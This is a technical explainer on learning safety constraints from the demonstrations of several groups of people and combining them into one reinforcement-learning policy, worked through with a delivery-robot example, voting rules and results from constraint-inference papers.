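# Combining constraints learned from different groups of people into one agent policy

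## Several groups, one agent: the problem and a worked example

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by collecting rewards. An agent that works among people must also respect prohibitions, and designers can rarely write them all down. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give the example of telling a friend to make toast in your kitchen. You would be surprised if plates got broken while the friend was making it, even though you never mentioned plates. One remedy is to have the agent infer these unspoken prohibitions from records of how people behave.

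People do not all observe the same prohibitions, but much of the research does not address this. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that allows the people it learns from to want different things, but assumes that the same prohibitions bind them all. For example, aggressive and cautious drivers face the same speed limits and lane boundaries. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a setting in which a user, the police and a manufacturer may all have a stake in what one agent does, each with different ethical considerations. An advisory component holds a separate reasoning model for each of them. The agent can still follow only one policy, so somebody has to choose a rule for combining the lists of prohibitions into one.

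### Policy, reward and constraint

A state describes the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability that the agent takes each available action in each state. The reward $r(s,a)$ measures how much taking action $a$ in state $s$ advances the agent's task. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the reward represents the agent's mission, while norms limit how the agent may pursue it. The best policy is then the one that earns the most reward among those that satisfy the norms.

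The standard way to write this down is the constrained Markov decision process, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, credit to Altman's work of 1999. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Each action carries a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward, and the designer sets a limit $\epsilon$ on the expected total cost:

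$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon$$

Each sum is over the time steps of a single run. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over all the runs the policy could produce, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

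How strict a constraint is depends on its limit and on whether the limit applies to the average or to every run. Suppose a robot incurs one unit of cost for each minute it stands in a corridor, ignoring discounting. A limit of 2 on the expected cost allows the robot to block the corridor for twenty minutes on one trip in ten if it never does so on the other nine. Wachi and colleagues also list stricter versions, in which the total must stay within the limit with probability 1, so the robot could never stand there for more than two minutes per trip. A hard prohibition rules out standing in the corridor altogether. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint hard when its limit equals the lowest cost any policy can incur, which earlier work commonly sets at zero. Any higher limit makes the constraint soft, which allows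 even a very costly act if it is improbable enough.

If costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that the forbidden act has probability zero, so a limit on the average cost can express an absolute ban. This no longer holds when costs can be negative. Kim and colleagues let costs range from −1 to 1, and in such a model a policy could in principle offset a violation with negative costs elsewhere.

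A constraint also differs from a penalty, which is a fixed deduction from the reward. A hard constraint still holds when the reward for breaking it rises, but a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. Liu and colleagues show this with two routes. The short route earns 10 and passes through a certain spot, while the longer one earns 9 and avoids it. People always take the longer route. A designer could explain their behavior by a ban on the spot or by a penalty of, say, 1.5 for entering it, since 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 is less than 9. In a second environment, the longer route earns only 8. An agent with the penalty now goes through the spot, because 8.5 is more than 8, while an agent with the ban still avoids it.

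One more quantity makes these constraints easier to handle. The occupancy measure of a policy is how often, with discounting, the policy leads the agent to take each action in each state:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,P^{\pi}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

The expected cost is a weighted sum of these frequencies, up to the factor $1-\gamma$, so a limit on cost becomes a linear inequality in $\rho^\pi$. A hard prohibition requires $\rho^\pi(s,a)=0$ for every forbidden action.

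### Prohibition sets and permitted sets

A demonstrator group is a set of people whose recorded behavior a designer treats as following the same constraints. Suppose there are $n$ such groups. The prohibition set $F_i$ of group $i$ contains the state-action pairs that the agent infers the group forbids. The state matters because waiting may be wrong in a narrow corridor but harmless beside a charging point. All other state-action pairs belong to the group's permitted set $P_i$. This follows the traditional scheme of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, in which an act is impermissible exactly when it is not permissible (*Deontic Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). $P_i$ therefore includes what the group requires, what it merely tolerates, and what it has never thought about.

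The simplest ways to combine the sets count objections. The union rule forbids an action if at least one group forbids it, and the intersection rule forbids an action only if every group does. A threshold rule forbids an action if at least $q$ of the $n$ groups forbid it:

$$F^{(q)} = \{(s,a) : \text{at least } q \text{ of the sets } F_1,\dots,F_n \text{ contain } (s,a)\}$$

Setting $q=1$ gives the union rule and $q=n$ the intersection rule. Raising $q$ can only remove prohibitions.

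The names invite a mistake, because they refer to prohibitions and turn round when applied to permissions. What remains after taking the union of the prohibition sets is what all the groups permit:

$$\text{everything outside } (F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_n) \;=\; P_1 \cap \dots \cap P_n$$

Intersecting the groups' prohibition sets leaves the union of their permitted sets. A programmer who stores each group's permitted actions and takes their union has therefore implemented the intersection rule, the most lenient of the family. This can cause mistakes in practice because researchers record different sets. Shah and colleagues record forbidden states, whereas Lindner and colleagues, as Liu and colleagues describe their method, use a safe set. The instruction "take the intersection" gives opposite results in the two notations.

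A constrained Markov decision process can have several costs, each with its own limit, so a designer might give each group one cost and set every limit to zero. Because a policy must satisfy all the constraints at once, this designer has adopted the union rule, perhaps without noticing.

### The robot at the junction

A delivery robot at a junction in a large building can cross a courtyard, cut through a queue of people, share a lift with passengers, or wait in the corridor until the way is clear. Its reward favors speed, and the options from fastest to slowest are the courtyard, the queue, the lift and waiting. The robot has inferred a prohibition set for each of three demonstrator groups from records of how they move about the building. Group A forbids the courtyard and the queue. Group B forbids the courtyard, the queue and the lift. Group C forbids the queue and waiting.

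A robot that served only one group would have no difficulty. It would take the lift for A, wait for B, and cross the courtyard for C. With all three groups to respect, the outcome depends on the rule:

| Action at the junction | Group A | Group B | Group C | Groups that forbid it | Union rule (q = 1) | Two-of-three vote (q = 2) | Intersection rule (q = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the courtyard | forbids | forbids | permits | 2 | forbids | forbids | permits |
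| Cut through the queue | forbids | forbids | forbids | 3 | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Share the lift | permits | forbids | permits | 1 | forbids | permits | permits |
| Wait in the corridor | permits | permits | forbids | 1 | forbids | permits | permits |

The union rule forbids all four actions, so no policy satisfies it at this junction, even though each group alone allows at least one. The robot takes the lift under the two-of-three vote and crosses the courtyard under the intersection rule, which forbids only the queue.

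The three rules in the table are not the only possible ones. In social choice theory, the study of how groups reach collective decisions, an aggregation rule is any function from a combination of votes to a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* shows how to count such functions. Three groups that each forbid or permit an action can vote in eight ways, and a rule can answer each of the eight with "forbid" or "permit", so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules for a single action. Only five of them depend solely on how many groups object and never lift a prohibition when another group objects. One of the five always forbids the action, one always permits it, and the other three are in the table. Rules outside these five have to use more information, such as which group objects, how strongly it objects, or what happens elsewhere along the robot's route.

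### Mistakes about one norm, or different norms

The table lists A's objection to the courtyard and C's lack of one without giving a reason for the difference. There are two quite different explanations.

One possibility is that a single courtyard norm applies to everyone in the building and somebody has it wrong. Perhaps C's members are new and don't know that the courtyard is closed to deliveries. The learning method may also be wrong. Shah and colleagues tested theirs on a small grid with 20 recorded routes, half from simulated travelers who preferred grass and half from travelers who preferred rock; water was off limits to both. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked several harmless squares that no traveler had entered. B's objection to the lift could be a similar error, if nobody in B ever had a reason to go upstairs.

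The other explanation is that nobody is wrong. A and B see the courtyard as a place for quiet, C sees it as a thoroughfare, and better information wouldn't change either view.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, make the same distinction between two views of voting. On the first view, voters have their own preferences, and the purpose of the vote is to find a compromise that serves their combined welfare. On the second, some options are better than others regardless of what anyone prefers, and each vote is a noisy estimate of which ones are better. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) traces the second view to Condorcet, who in 1785 modeled voters as ranking each pair of options correctly with a fixed probability.

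If the groups are making mistakes about one norm, combining them is an estimation problem, and the number of objections is evidence. Suppose that each group is right about any given action with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and that an action is as likely to be forbidden as not before anyone looks at the records. Two groups forbid crossing the courtyard and one permits it. The probability of that pattern is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if the true norm forbids crossing, and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if it permits crossing. The first is four times the second, so the probability that the courtyard is off limits is 80 percent. The same calculation gives about 98 percent for the queue and only 20 percent for the lift and for waiting. An agent that forbids whatever is more likely forbidden than not would therefore get the two-of-three result.

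That answer depends on the assumptions about error. If A and B copy each other, their two objections count as one, and the odds that the courtyard is off-limits fall to even. If groups often overlook real prohibitions but seldom invent false ones, a single objection is stronger evidence than a single permission, and the best threshold drops. Conitzer and Sandholm make the general point that a model of how votes go wrong determines the most likely correct outcome for any set of votes, and that this mapping from votes to outcomes is itself a voting rule.

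If the groups hold different norms, the figure of 80 percent doesn't describe any fact about the courtyard, and C's permission reflects its own norm rather than a failed attempt to report A's. Arguments for the wisdom of crowds rest on jury theorems, and Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems* that the main metaphysical assumption of these theorems is that one of the alternatives is objectively correct. Without that assumption, adding groups brings the agent no closer to an answer. The designer has to ask instead what the groups owe one another, including whether a group that minds a great deal should prevail over two that mind a little.

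The two readings can support the same rule. When there are only two options, for example, social choice theory offers one argument for majority rule based on fair procedure and another based on accuracy. But the readings differ on what would count as getting it wrong, and so on which further facts matter. On the error reading, a designer would want to know how reliable each group is and whether the groups' mistakes are independent. On the other reading, those facts are irrelevant, and the stakes for each group matter more.

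A prohibition set by itself does not show which reading is correct, because B's record contains no lift rides whether B objects to them or never needed one. More records can help, since chance errors should fade while real differences should persist. But a group that never goes upstairs will leave the same gap however long it is observed. The choice of learning method can also decide the question before any data are collected. Liu and colleagues treat inferring one constraint shared by several types of agent as a separate problem from inferring a different constraint for each type. A designer who picks a method for the shared problem assumes that the groups agree, and the method then cannot represent a real difference between them. That assumption may also be right for one action and wrong for another. For example, all three groups may follow the same norm about the queue but really disagree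 about the courtyard.

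## Learning constraints group by group, or from pooled demonstrations

In the table for the robot at the junction, the three prohibition sets were given. A designer who has only records of how people move has to infer these sets, either separately for each group or from everyone's records pooled together. Pooling the records combines the groups' prohibitions before anyone has chosen a rule for combining them.

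### Inferring a prohibition from what people avoid

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers unknown constraints from demonstrations, which are recordings of people carrying out a task. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* that behavior alone rarely shows whether someone is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward or doing both. Group B may wait in the corridor because its members believe the lift is off limits, or because they like standing there. The method therefore usually takes the reward as known, so that when people pass up reward, it can attribute their choice to a constraint.

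*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with an agent that can cross either of two bridges to reach its goal. The agent earns more reward the sooner it arrives, and the lower bridge is quicker. In the real world a lion occupies the lower bridge, so people who know about it take the upper one, but the simulator in which the agent trains has no lion. The agent first learns from the reward alone and takes the lower bridge. Because people never went that way, even though they would have earned more, the method marks the lower bridge as forbidden. It then trains a new policy under that constraint, compares it with the people's demonstrations, and repeats the cycle until the policy behaves as they do.

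Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a statistical problem. They assume that people choose better-rewarded runs more often, but not always. Let $R(\tau)$ be the total reward of a run $\tau$, and let $\mathbb{1}^{C}(\tau)$ equal 1 if the run contains nothing from the constraint set $C$ and 0 otherwise. In an environment without chance events, the probability of a run is

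$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}^{C}(\tau)}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta R(\tau')}\,\mathbb{1}^{C}(\tau')$$

The number $\beta$ measures how closely people pursue the reward. At zero they act at random, and as it grows they almost always choose the best run. For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ independent demonstrations, the method looks for the constraint set that makes the whole record most probable:

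$$C^{*} = \arg\max_{C}\; \frac{1}{Z(C)^{N}} \prod_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} e^{\beta R(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}^{C}(\tau)$$

A set that forbids anything in the record makes the product zero, so the method can never choose it. The best remaining set has the smallest $Z(C)$, so it rules out as much as possible of what unconstrained people would probably have done. Scobee and Sastry start with no constraints and repeatedly add the one that raises the probability most.

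Suppose that at the junction the courtyard is worth 4, the queue 3, the lift 2 and waiting 1, with $\beta = 1$. People who observed no prohibitions would cross the courtyard on 64 percent of their trips, cut through the queue on 24 percent, take the lift on 9 percent and wait on 3 percent. Suppose also that group A made ten trips, seven by lift and three by waiting. Forbidding the courtyard makes each of these trips 2.8 times as probable, and forbidding the queue as well multiplies that probability by another 3. Together, the two prohibitions make the full set of ten trips more than a billion times as probable. The method adds no more prohibitions because group A both took the lift and waited.

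Forbidding an action that nobody took never makes the demonstrations less probable, so the method tends to forbid too much. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore defines the goal as the minimum constraint set that best explains the data. Anwar and colleagues add to their objective a term that favors allowing actions.

### Pooled records already combine the groups

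Suppose the designer now pools all three groups' records. A's trips include lift rides and waits, B's are all waits, and C's are mostly courtyard crossings with an occasional lift ride. Nobody cut through the queue, so cutting through is the only action the method can forbid. Pooling gives the same result as the intersection rule, although the designer never chose that rule.

To see why this holds in general, let $D_i$ be the set of state-action pairs in group $i$'s records. If the group follows its own norms, $D_i$ lies inside its permitted set $P_i$. The maximum-likelihood method can forbid only pairs outside $D_1 \cup \dots \cup D_n$. If every group has demonstrated everything it permits, the pairs outside this union are exactly $F_1 \cap \dots \cap F_n$. In practice, pooling only approximates the intersection rule. Real records have gaps, so the learned constraints may also forbid harmless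 actions that nobody happened to take, and a method that stops early may miss some actions that every group forbids.

Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and they hope later work will relax this requirement. They have in mind demonstrations that break a constraint most people respect. When demonstrations from several groups are pooled, the requirement also means that one courtyard crossing by a member of C stops the method from learning a prohibition that A and B have obeyed on thousands of trips.

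The outcome changes when a neural network replaces the strict yes-or-no test. In large environments, a method cannot check every state-action pair separately. Anwar and colleagues therefore train a classifier $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ whose score is near 1 for permitted actions and near 0 for forbidden ones. The score of a run, $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, is the product of the scores of its steps. Let $g(\tau)$ be the gradient of $\log \zeta_\theta(\tau)$, the direction in which a change to the network's parameters $\theta$ raises it fastest. Training moves the parameters in the direction

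$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} g(\tau) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[g(\tau)\big]$$

The sum raises the scores of what people did, and the subtracted term lowers the scores of what the agent's current policy does. The sum runs over all $N$ demonstrations, whoever made them, so a group that supplies 90 percent of the demonstrations supplies 90 percent of the terms that raise scores.

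With only one decision per trip, the end point of this training has a simple form. Each action's score is proportional to its share of the recorded trips divided by $e^{\beta r(a)}$, and the term that favors permission pushes the highest score to 1. Given A's records alone, with the frequencies that the model predicts for A, the formula returns 1 for the lift and for waiting and 0 for the rest, as it should. Pooled records give quite different results depending on how many trips come from each group:

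| Recorded trips, A : B : C | Courtyard | Queue | Lift | Waiting | Forbidden if the cutoff is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | courtyard, queue, lift |
| 1 : 1 : 10 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.56 | 1 | courtyard, queue |
| 1 : 1 : 100 | 0.94 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | queue, waiting |

The three rows reproduce B's prohibition set, then A's, then C's. The groups' norms are the same in every row, and only the number of recordings changes. A designer who happened to install most of the cameras near C's offices would get C's norms. Equal amounts of data don't produce a majority vote either. In the top row, the courtyard scores only 0.03 even though C crosses it on 88 percent of its trips, because the model predicts that people would choose such a well-rewarded action far more often if it were permitted. The exact scores depend on the assumed rewards and the cutoff, but the amount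 of data from each group would matter under other assumptions too.

Soft constraints, which tolerate some violations, raise a related problem. Gaurav and colleagues developed a method for learning them because this tolerance is useful when sensors are noisy or people sometimes lapse. But in an equal pool of the three groups' trips, 29 percent cross the courtyard, and a soft constraint fitted to that pool might let the robot cross just as often. That would match no group's view, since A and B think the robot should never cross and C sees no reason for a limit.

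### Mixtures that no group would accept

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, do without a known reward. Their method, CoCoRL, starts from several demonstrated policies that may serve different purposes but all obey the same constraints. It describes each policy $\pi_i$ by $f(\pi_i)$, the discounted totals of certain features it produces, such as speed or crashes. In a small environment, the occupancy measure can serve as the description. CoCoRL then treats as safe every policy whose description is a weighted average of the demonstrated ones:

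$$S = \Big\{\pi : f(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i f(\pi_i),\;\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i = 1 \Big\}$$

Geometrically, $S$ is the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Policies in $S$ are safe because expected cost is linear in these descriptions, so if two policies each stay within a limit, any mixture of them does too. Lindner and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, a designer cannot guarantee the safety of any policy outside $S$.

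The proof needs a common cost function and a common limit. Suppose instead that A has a cost function of its own, $J_A$ is the expected cost under it, and the robot follows A's policy with weight $\lambda$ and C's with weight $1-\lambda$. A's expected cost is then

$$\lambda J_A(\pi_A) + (1-\lambda) J_A(\pi_C)$$

A's limit applies to $J_A(\pi_A)$ but not to $J_A(\pi_C)$. If A forbids the courtyard absolutely and C's policy crosses it, giving C's policy any positive weight breaks A's prohibition.

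Group B always waits, and group C crosses the courtyard. The convex hull of their two policies includes one that crosses on half the trips and waits on the rest. Neither group would accept that policy, or any other mixture of the two, because B forbids crossing and C forbids waiting.

A robot doesn't need such a mixture if its reward is linear in the same features and nothing else restricts it, because the best reward in a convex hull is always available at one of its corners, and each corner is a demonstrated policy. The robot could cross the courtyard on every trip, which obeys C and ignores B. Mixtures become attractive once the designer adds another limit. For example, if the groundskeeper lets the robot use the courtyard on at most half its trips, the best policy in the hull crosses on half of them and waits on the rest, so every trip breaks one group's norm. Mixing can also help when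 the groups' limits are soft. If B could tolerate crossings on half the trips and C could tolerate waiting on the other half, alternating would be acceptable to both.

The experiments did not test any of this because all the simulated demonstrators had the same constraints. In 10-by-10 grids, with 100 random seeds, CoCoRL consistently produced safe policies, whereas the methods that inferred a reward instead did not. In a driving simulation, it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When the search found no policy within the safe set, the car stood still before the intersection by default. These results are good for drivers who differ in their routes and preferences but follow the same rules of the road, though they provide no evidence about drivers who follow different rules.

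### Separating the demonstrators first

The obvious remedy is to sort the demonstrations by group before learning constraints. Qiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, do this for demonstrations that have no group labels. Their method, MMICRL, relies on each occupancy measure belonging to exactly one policy, so if two groups follow different policies, they must differ in how often they take some action in some state.

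MMICRL trains a density model that estimates how probable each state-action pair is for each type of demonstrator. It adds up the log-probabilities over a whole trajectory and assigns the trajectory to the type with the highest total. It uses whole trajectories because different types often do the same thing at a given moment. The method then learns a separate constraint from each type's trajectories and trains a policy for each type under that constraint. It repeats these steps, and better policies lead to more accurate assignment of trajectories to types.

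The main tests used four simulated robots, each in two versions with opposite constraints. In the half-cheetah environment, for example, the constraint for one version concerned positions at or below −3 and the constraint for the other concerned positions at or above 3. Qiao and colleagues compared MMICRL with several alternatives, including a maximum-entropy method that learned a single constraint from everyone's data. The table gives the share of runs in which each version of the robot violated its constraint:

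| Simulated robot | One constraint for everyone (version 1 / version 2) | Separate constraints, MMICRL (version 1 / version 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| Ant | 0% / 67% | 0% / 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% / 100% | 55% / 28% |
| Walker | 100% / 100% | 31% / 25% |

Separating the types clearly helped, though the swimmer and the walker still broke their constraints often. The rates come from only three training seeds, and many of the nonzero ones have standard deviations of 14 to 25 percentage points. In a separate test on small grids, the single-constraint method recovered only one type's constraint, much as the pooled classifier at the junction returned one group's prohibition set. The ant's rates of 0 and 67 percent are also what one would expect if a shared constraint suits one type and fails the other.

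The method also recovered from a poor initial sorting, in which Qiao and colleagues gave random wrong labels to 20 percent of the trajectories in the first round of training. In a preliminary test based on recorded highway traffic, one type of car kept at least 20 meters from other cars and a second type kept at least 40. The learned policies kept all distances above 20 meters for the first type and most distances above 40 for the second.

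MMICRL assumes that no two types behave identically, so it cannot separate groups that hold different norms but act alike in the records. It also uses one reward function for all types, so if A's members avoid the courtyard only because they dislike gravel, the method will infer that they are prohibited from entering it.

It also produces one policy per type instead of combining the constraints. This makes sense for trucks and cars, since each vehicle belongs to one type. The delivery robot belongs to none of the three groups, so its designer still has to choose a rule for combining their constraints after sorting the records. That choice can make a large difference. In the half-cheetah example, if one version is barred from positions at or below −3 and the other from positions at or above 3, the union rule confines a single robot to positions between −3 and 3, while the intersection rule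 forbids nothing.

### One constraint shared by people with different purposes

Other methods assume that people differ only in what they want and that the same constraint binds them all. Pooling demonstrations then helps, as Kim and colleagues found with ten tasks in one maze. A simulated four-legged robot had to reach a different goal in each task. It could walk through the walls but was penalized for doing so. The learner had to infer the walls' locations from the reward for each task and demonstrations by experts who did not walk through them.

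Data from a single task produced false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. The expert had walked only one route, and the learner tended to forbid the places that route had missed. Kim and colleagues also learned ten constraints separately, one per task, but neither averaging them nor taking their maximum worked. Training one constraint on the data from all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls.

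Taking the maximum of ten constraints amounts to the union rule, because a location counts as forbidden if any of the ten forbids it. Averaging them and then applying a cutoff resembles a threshold rule. The experiment therefore compares pooling with rules that combine separately learned prohibitions. Pooling did better because a safe walk through a location in any task showed that the location was permitted in all of them. That inference is valid for walls but not for the courtyard, where C's crossings do not show that A permits them.

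Recovering a constraint exactly takes far more data. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible if the learner sees as many optimal policies as there are state-action pairs, provided that each policy forgoes some reward because of the constraint and none is a mixture of the others. For a building with 100 locations and 5 actions in each, the learner would need 500 policies. Kim and colleagues also prove a weaker result that requires fewer tasks. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, then with enough of them the agent will do nearly as well as the experts, and nearly as safely, on average over new tasks from that distribution.

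MOCI, a 2026 method from Shah and colleagues, does not require known rewards or labeled demonstrations. It estimates the probability that each recorded route came from each type of person, then adjusts each type's preferences to fit the routes that type probably produced. Next, it adds states that nobody visited to the shared constraint set one at a time, as long as each addition makes the whole record more probable by at least a preset amount. It then repeats the cycle. The designer has to specify the number of types in advance.

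On a 5 by 5 grid, Shah and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.027 between the true constraints and those MOCI recovered. The error was 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method that McPherson, Stocking and Sastry published in 2021, and 0.36 for the method of Anwar and colleagues. Another test by Shah and colleagues suggests that little of this improvement comes from separating the two types. Across 50 random sets of demonstrations, MOCI had an error of 0.023 when it modeled two types and 0.027 when it treated everyone as one type, with standard deviations above 0.03. Most of the improvement must come from something else, perhaps from estimating a reward instead of taking one as given.

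MOCI never forbids a state that anyone has visited. If the groups held different prohibitions, it would keep their preferences separate but combine their prohibitions roughly as the intersection rule does.

### When a group's record is silent

B's missing lift rides could reflect an objection or just a lack of any reason to go upstairs, and any group's records can have such gaps. A prohibition set has only two values, so the designer must count every gap as either an objection or a permission. It is better to let each group's vote on an action take three values:

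- The group **permits** the action if its members have taken it.
- The group **forbids** the action if they had ample opportunity and reason to take it and never did.
- The group is **silent** in all other cases.

The likelihood model can distinguish the last two. Suppose a group's members have been in a state $m$ times without taking a certain action. If they permitted the action and would take it with probability $p$ each time, the probability that they would never have taken it is $(1-p)^m$. A tiny value suggests a prohibition, and a large one means the group is silent. If the group was never in that state, $m$ is zero and the value is 1.

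Suppose group C has made twenty trips through the junction without cutting through the queue or waiting. A group with no prohibitions would cut through on 24 percent of its trips, so it would have about a 0.4 percent chance of making twenty trips without doing so. C therefore very probably forbids cutting through. The trips are much weaker evidence that C forbids waiting, because the other options are quicker. A group that forbade only cutting through would wait on about 4 percent of its trips, so it would have a 42 percent chance of making twenty trips without waiting. It would take seventy such trips to bring this chance below 5 percent.

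The same test depends on knowing what people want. If B's members valued the lift as the robot does, twenty trips without a ride would be strong evidence of a prohibition. But if they all work on the ground floor and have no use for the lift, $p$ is close to zero and the gap shows nothing. The table applies the union rule to the three-valued votes, assuming that this is the case:

| Action at the junction | Group A | Group B | Group C | Union rule if silence counts as prohibition | Union rule if silence counts as no objection |
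|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the courtyard | forbids | forbids | permits | forbids | forbids |
| Cut through the queue | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Share the lift | permits | silent | permits | forbids | permits |
| Wait in the corridor | permits | permits | silent | forbids | permits |

If a group's silence about an action counts as prohibition, the robot has no permitted action. This is the same deadlock as in the original table, even though no group in this version has shown any objection to the lift or to waiting. If silence counts as no objection, the robot takes the lift.

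If a group's records count as prohibiting any action they don't include, a gap in one group's records is enough for the union rule to forbid an action for everybody. Adding groups makes this more likely. If each of ten groups has an independent 20 percent chance of having no record of a harmless action, the union rule will forbid that action 89 percent of the time. The intersection rule is much less sensitive to these gaps because it allows the action if any one group's records include it.

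Counting silence as permission can also be a mistake, because C's members may object to waiting but never have had occasion to show it. The robot would then block a corridor whose users mind, and the designer would learn of the objection only from their complaints. If an action could injure someone, treating silence as a prohibition is safer until there is better evidence. To find out whether C's members object to waiting in a corridor, the designer could collect the seventy trips or just ask them.

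## The union rule: forbidding whatever any group forbids

Once a designer has a prohibition set for each group, the simplest way to respect every group is the union rule, which forbids any action that at least one group forbids. In each state, the robot picks the action with the highest reward among those that every group permits.

A designer can also apply the rule to whole policies, by giving each group its own cost function $c_i$ and its own limit $\epsilon_i$. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of a policy and $J_i(\pi)$ its expected discounted cost to group $i$. The robot then solves a single problem with $n$ limits:

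$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \le \epsilon_i \;\text{ for } i = 1,\dots,n$$

The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls a policy feasible if it satisfies every constraint, and a problem infeasible if no policy does.

If each $c_i$ is positive on $F_i$ and zero everywhere else, and every limit is zero, this gives the same hard prohibitions as the action-by-action rule. Positive limits make the constraints soft.

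Even with zero limits, the policy version also rules out actions that make a later violation inevitable. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a state infeasible if a later violation is already inevitable. In its emergency braking example, the constraint covers only the next step, so the car obeys the constraint until it is too close to stop. Similarly, if a passage leads only to a junction where each action is forbidden by at least one group, the robot must stay out of the passage, even though no group objects to the passage itself.

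### What each group's limit costs

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limits into prices:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \big(J_i(\pi) - \epsilon_i\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i$ for group $i$'s limit is the penalty the robot receives for each unit of cost $c_i$ to that group. With the multipliers fixed, the robot faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multipliers. A multiplier rises when the policy exceeds the group's limit and falls, though never below zero, when the policy stays below it. Liu and colleagues note that the penalized problem has the same optimal value as the original.

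At the optimum, and under standard regularity conditions, the multiplier equals the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the designer relaxes that group's limit. *CLAUSE* (2025) states this for a problem with several budgets:

$$\frac{\partial J_r^{*}}{\partial \epsilon_i} = \lambda_i^{*}$$

This rate is the constraint's shadow price. A limit that the best policy does not reach has a price of zero.

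At the junction, the courtyard is still worth 4, the queue 3, the lift 2 and waiting 1. An action counts as one violation for each group that forbids it. Suppose A tolerates violations on 10 percent of trips, B on 60 percent and C on 50 percent. The best policy crosses the courtyard on 10 percent of trips, takes the lift on 50 percent and waits on 40 percent, for an average reward of 1.8. Each extra violation that A allows would add 2 to the reward, because the robot could replace a lift ride with a courtyard crossing. Each extra violation that B allows would add 1, because the robot could replace a wait with a lift ride. Extra violations allowed by C would add nothing, because the robot already waits less often than C allows.

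These numbers measure how much each group's constraint lowers the robot's task performance. They don't measure how much the group cares about the constraint, and group C may care the most.

The prices become ambiguous when the limits are absolute. Without C, and with the limits of A and B at zero, the robot can only wait. If A alone relaxed its limit, nothing would change, because B forbids everything that A forbids. If B alone relaxed its limit, the robot could replace waits with lift rides and gain 1 each time. If both did, it could cross the courtyard and gain 3. Prices of 2 for A and 1 for B solve the problem, and so do prices of 0 for A and 3 for B. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) shows that in problems without a smooth optimum, any valid multiplier is only an upper bound on the shadow price, and recommends taking the smallest. The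 smallest prices here are 0 for A and 1 for B, which are right if only one group relaxes its limit but miss most of the gain if both do.

An experiment by Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, shows the same effect in a simulated car. The car had to reach goals under three separate limits, on entering hazardous areas, touching vases and setting vases in motion. A single trained policy accepted different limits as inputs, so they could relax one at a time:

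| Limits relaxed from 0 to 25 | Average return |
|---|---|
| None | −0.33 |
| Hazards | 2.36 |
| Vase contact | 2.17 |
| Vase motion | 6.58 |
| Hazards and vase motion | 13.30 |

Relaxing only the limit on hazards raised the car's reward by 2.7, and relaxing only the limit on vase motion raised it by 6.9, but relaxing both raised it by 13.6. Examining the limits one by one would have underestimated how much the full set reduces reward. The car also failed to keep the strictest limits. With all three set to zero, it earned nothing and still incurred an average total cost of 4.3. A benchmark's designers set these limits for types of damage, but limits from different groups can overlap in the same way.

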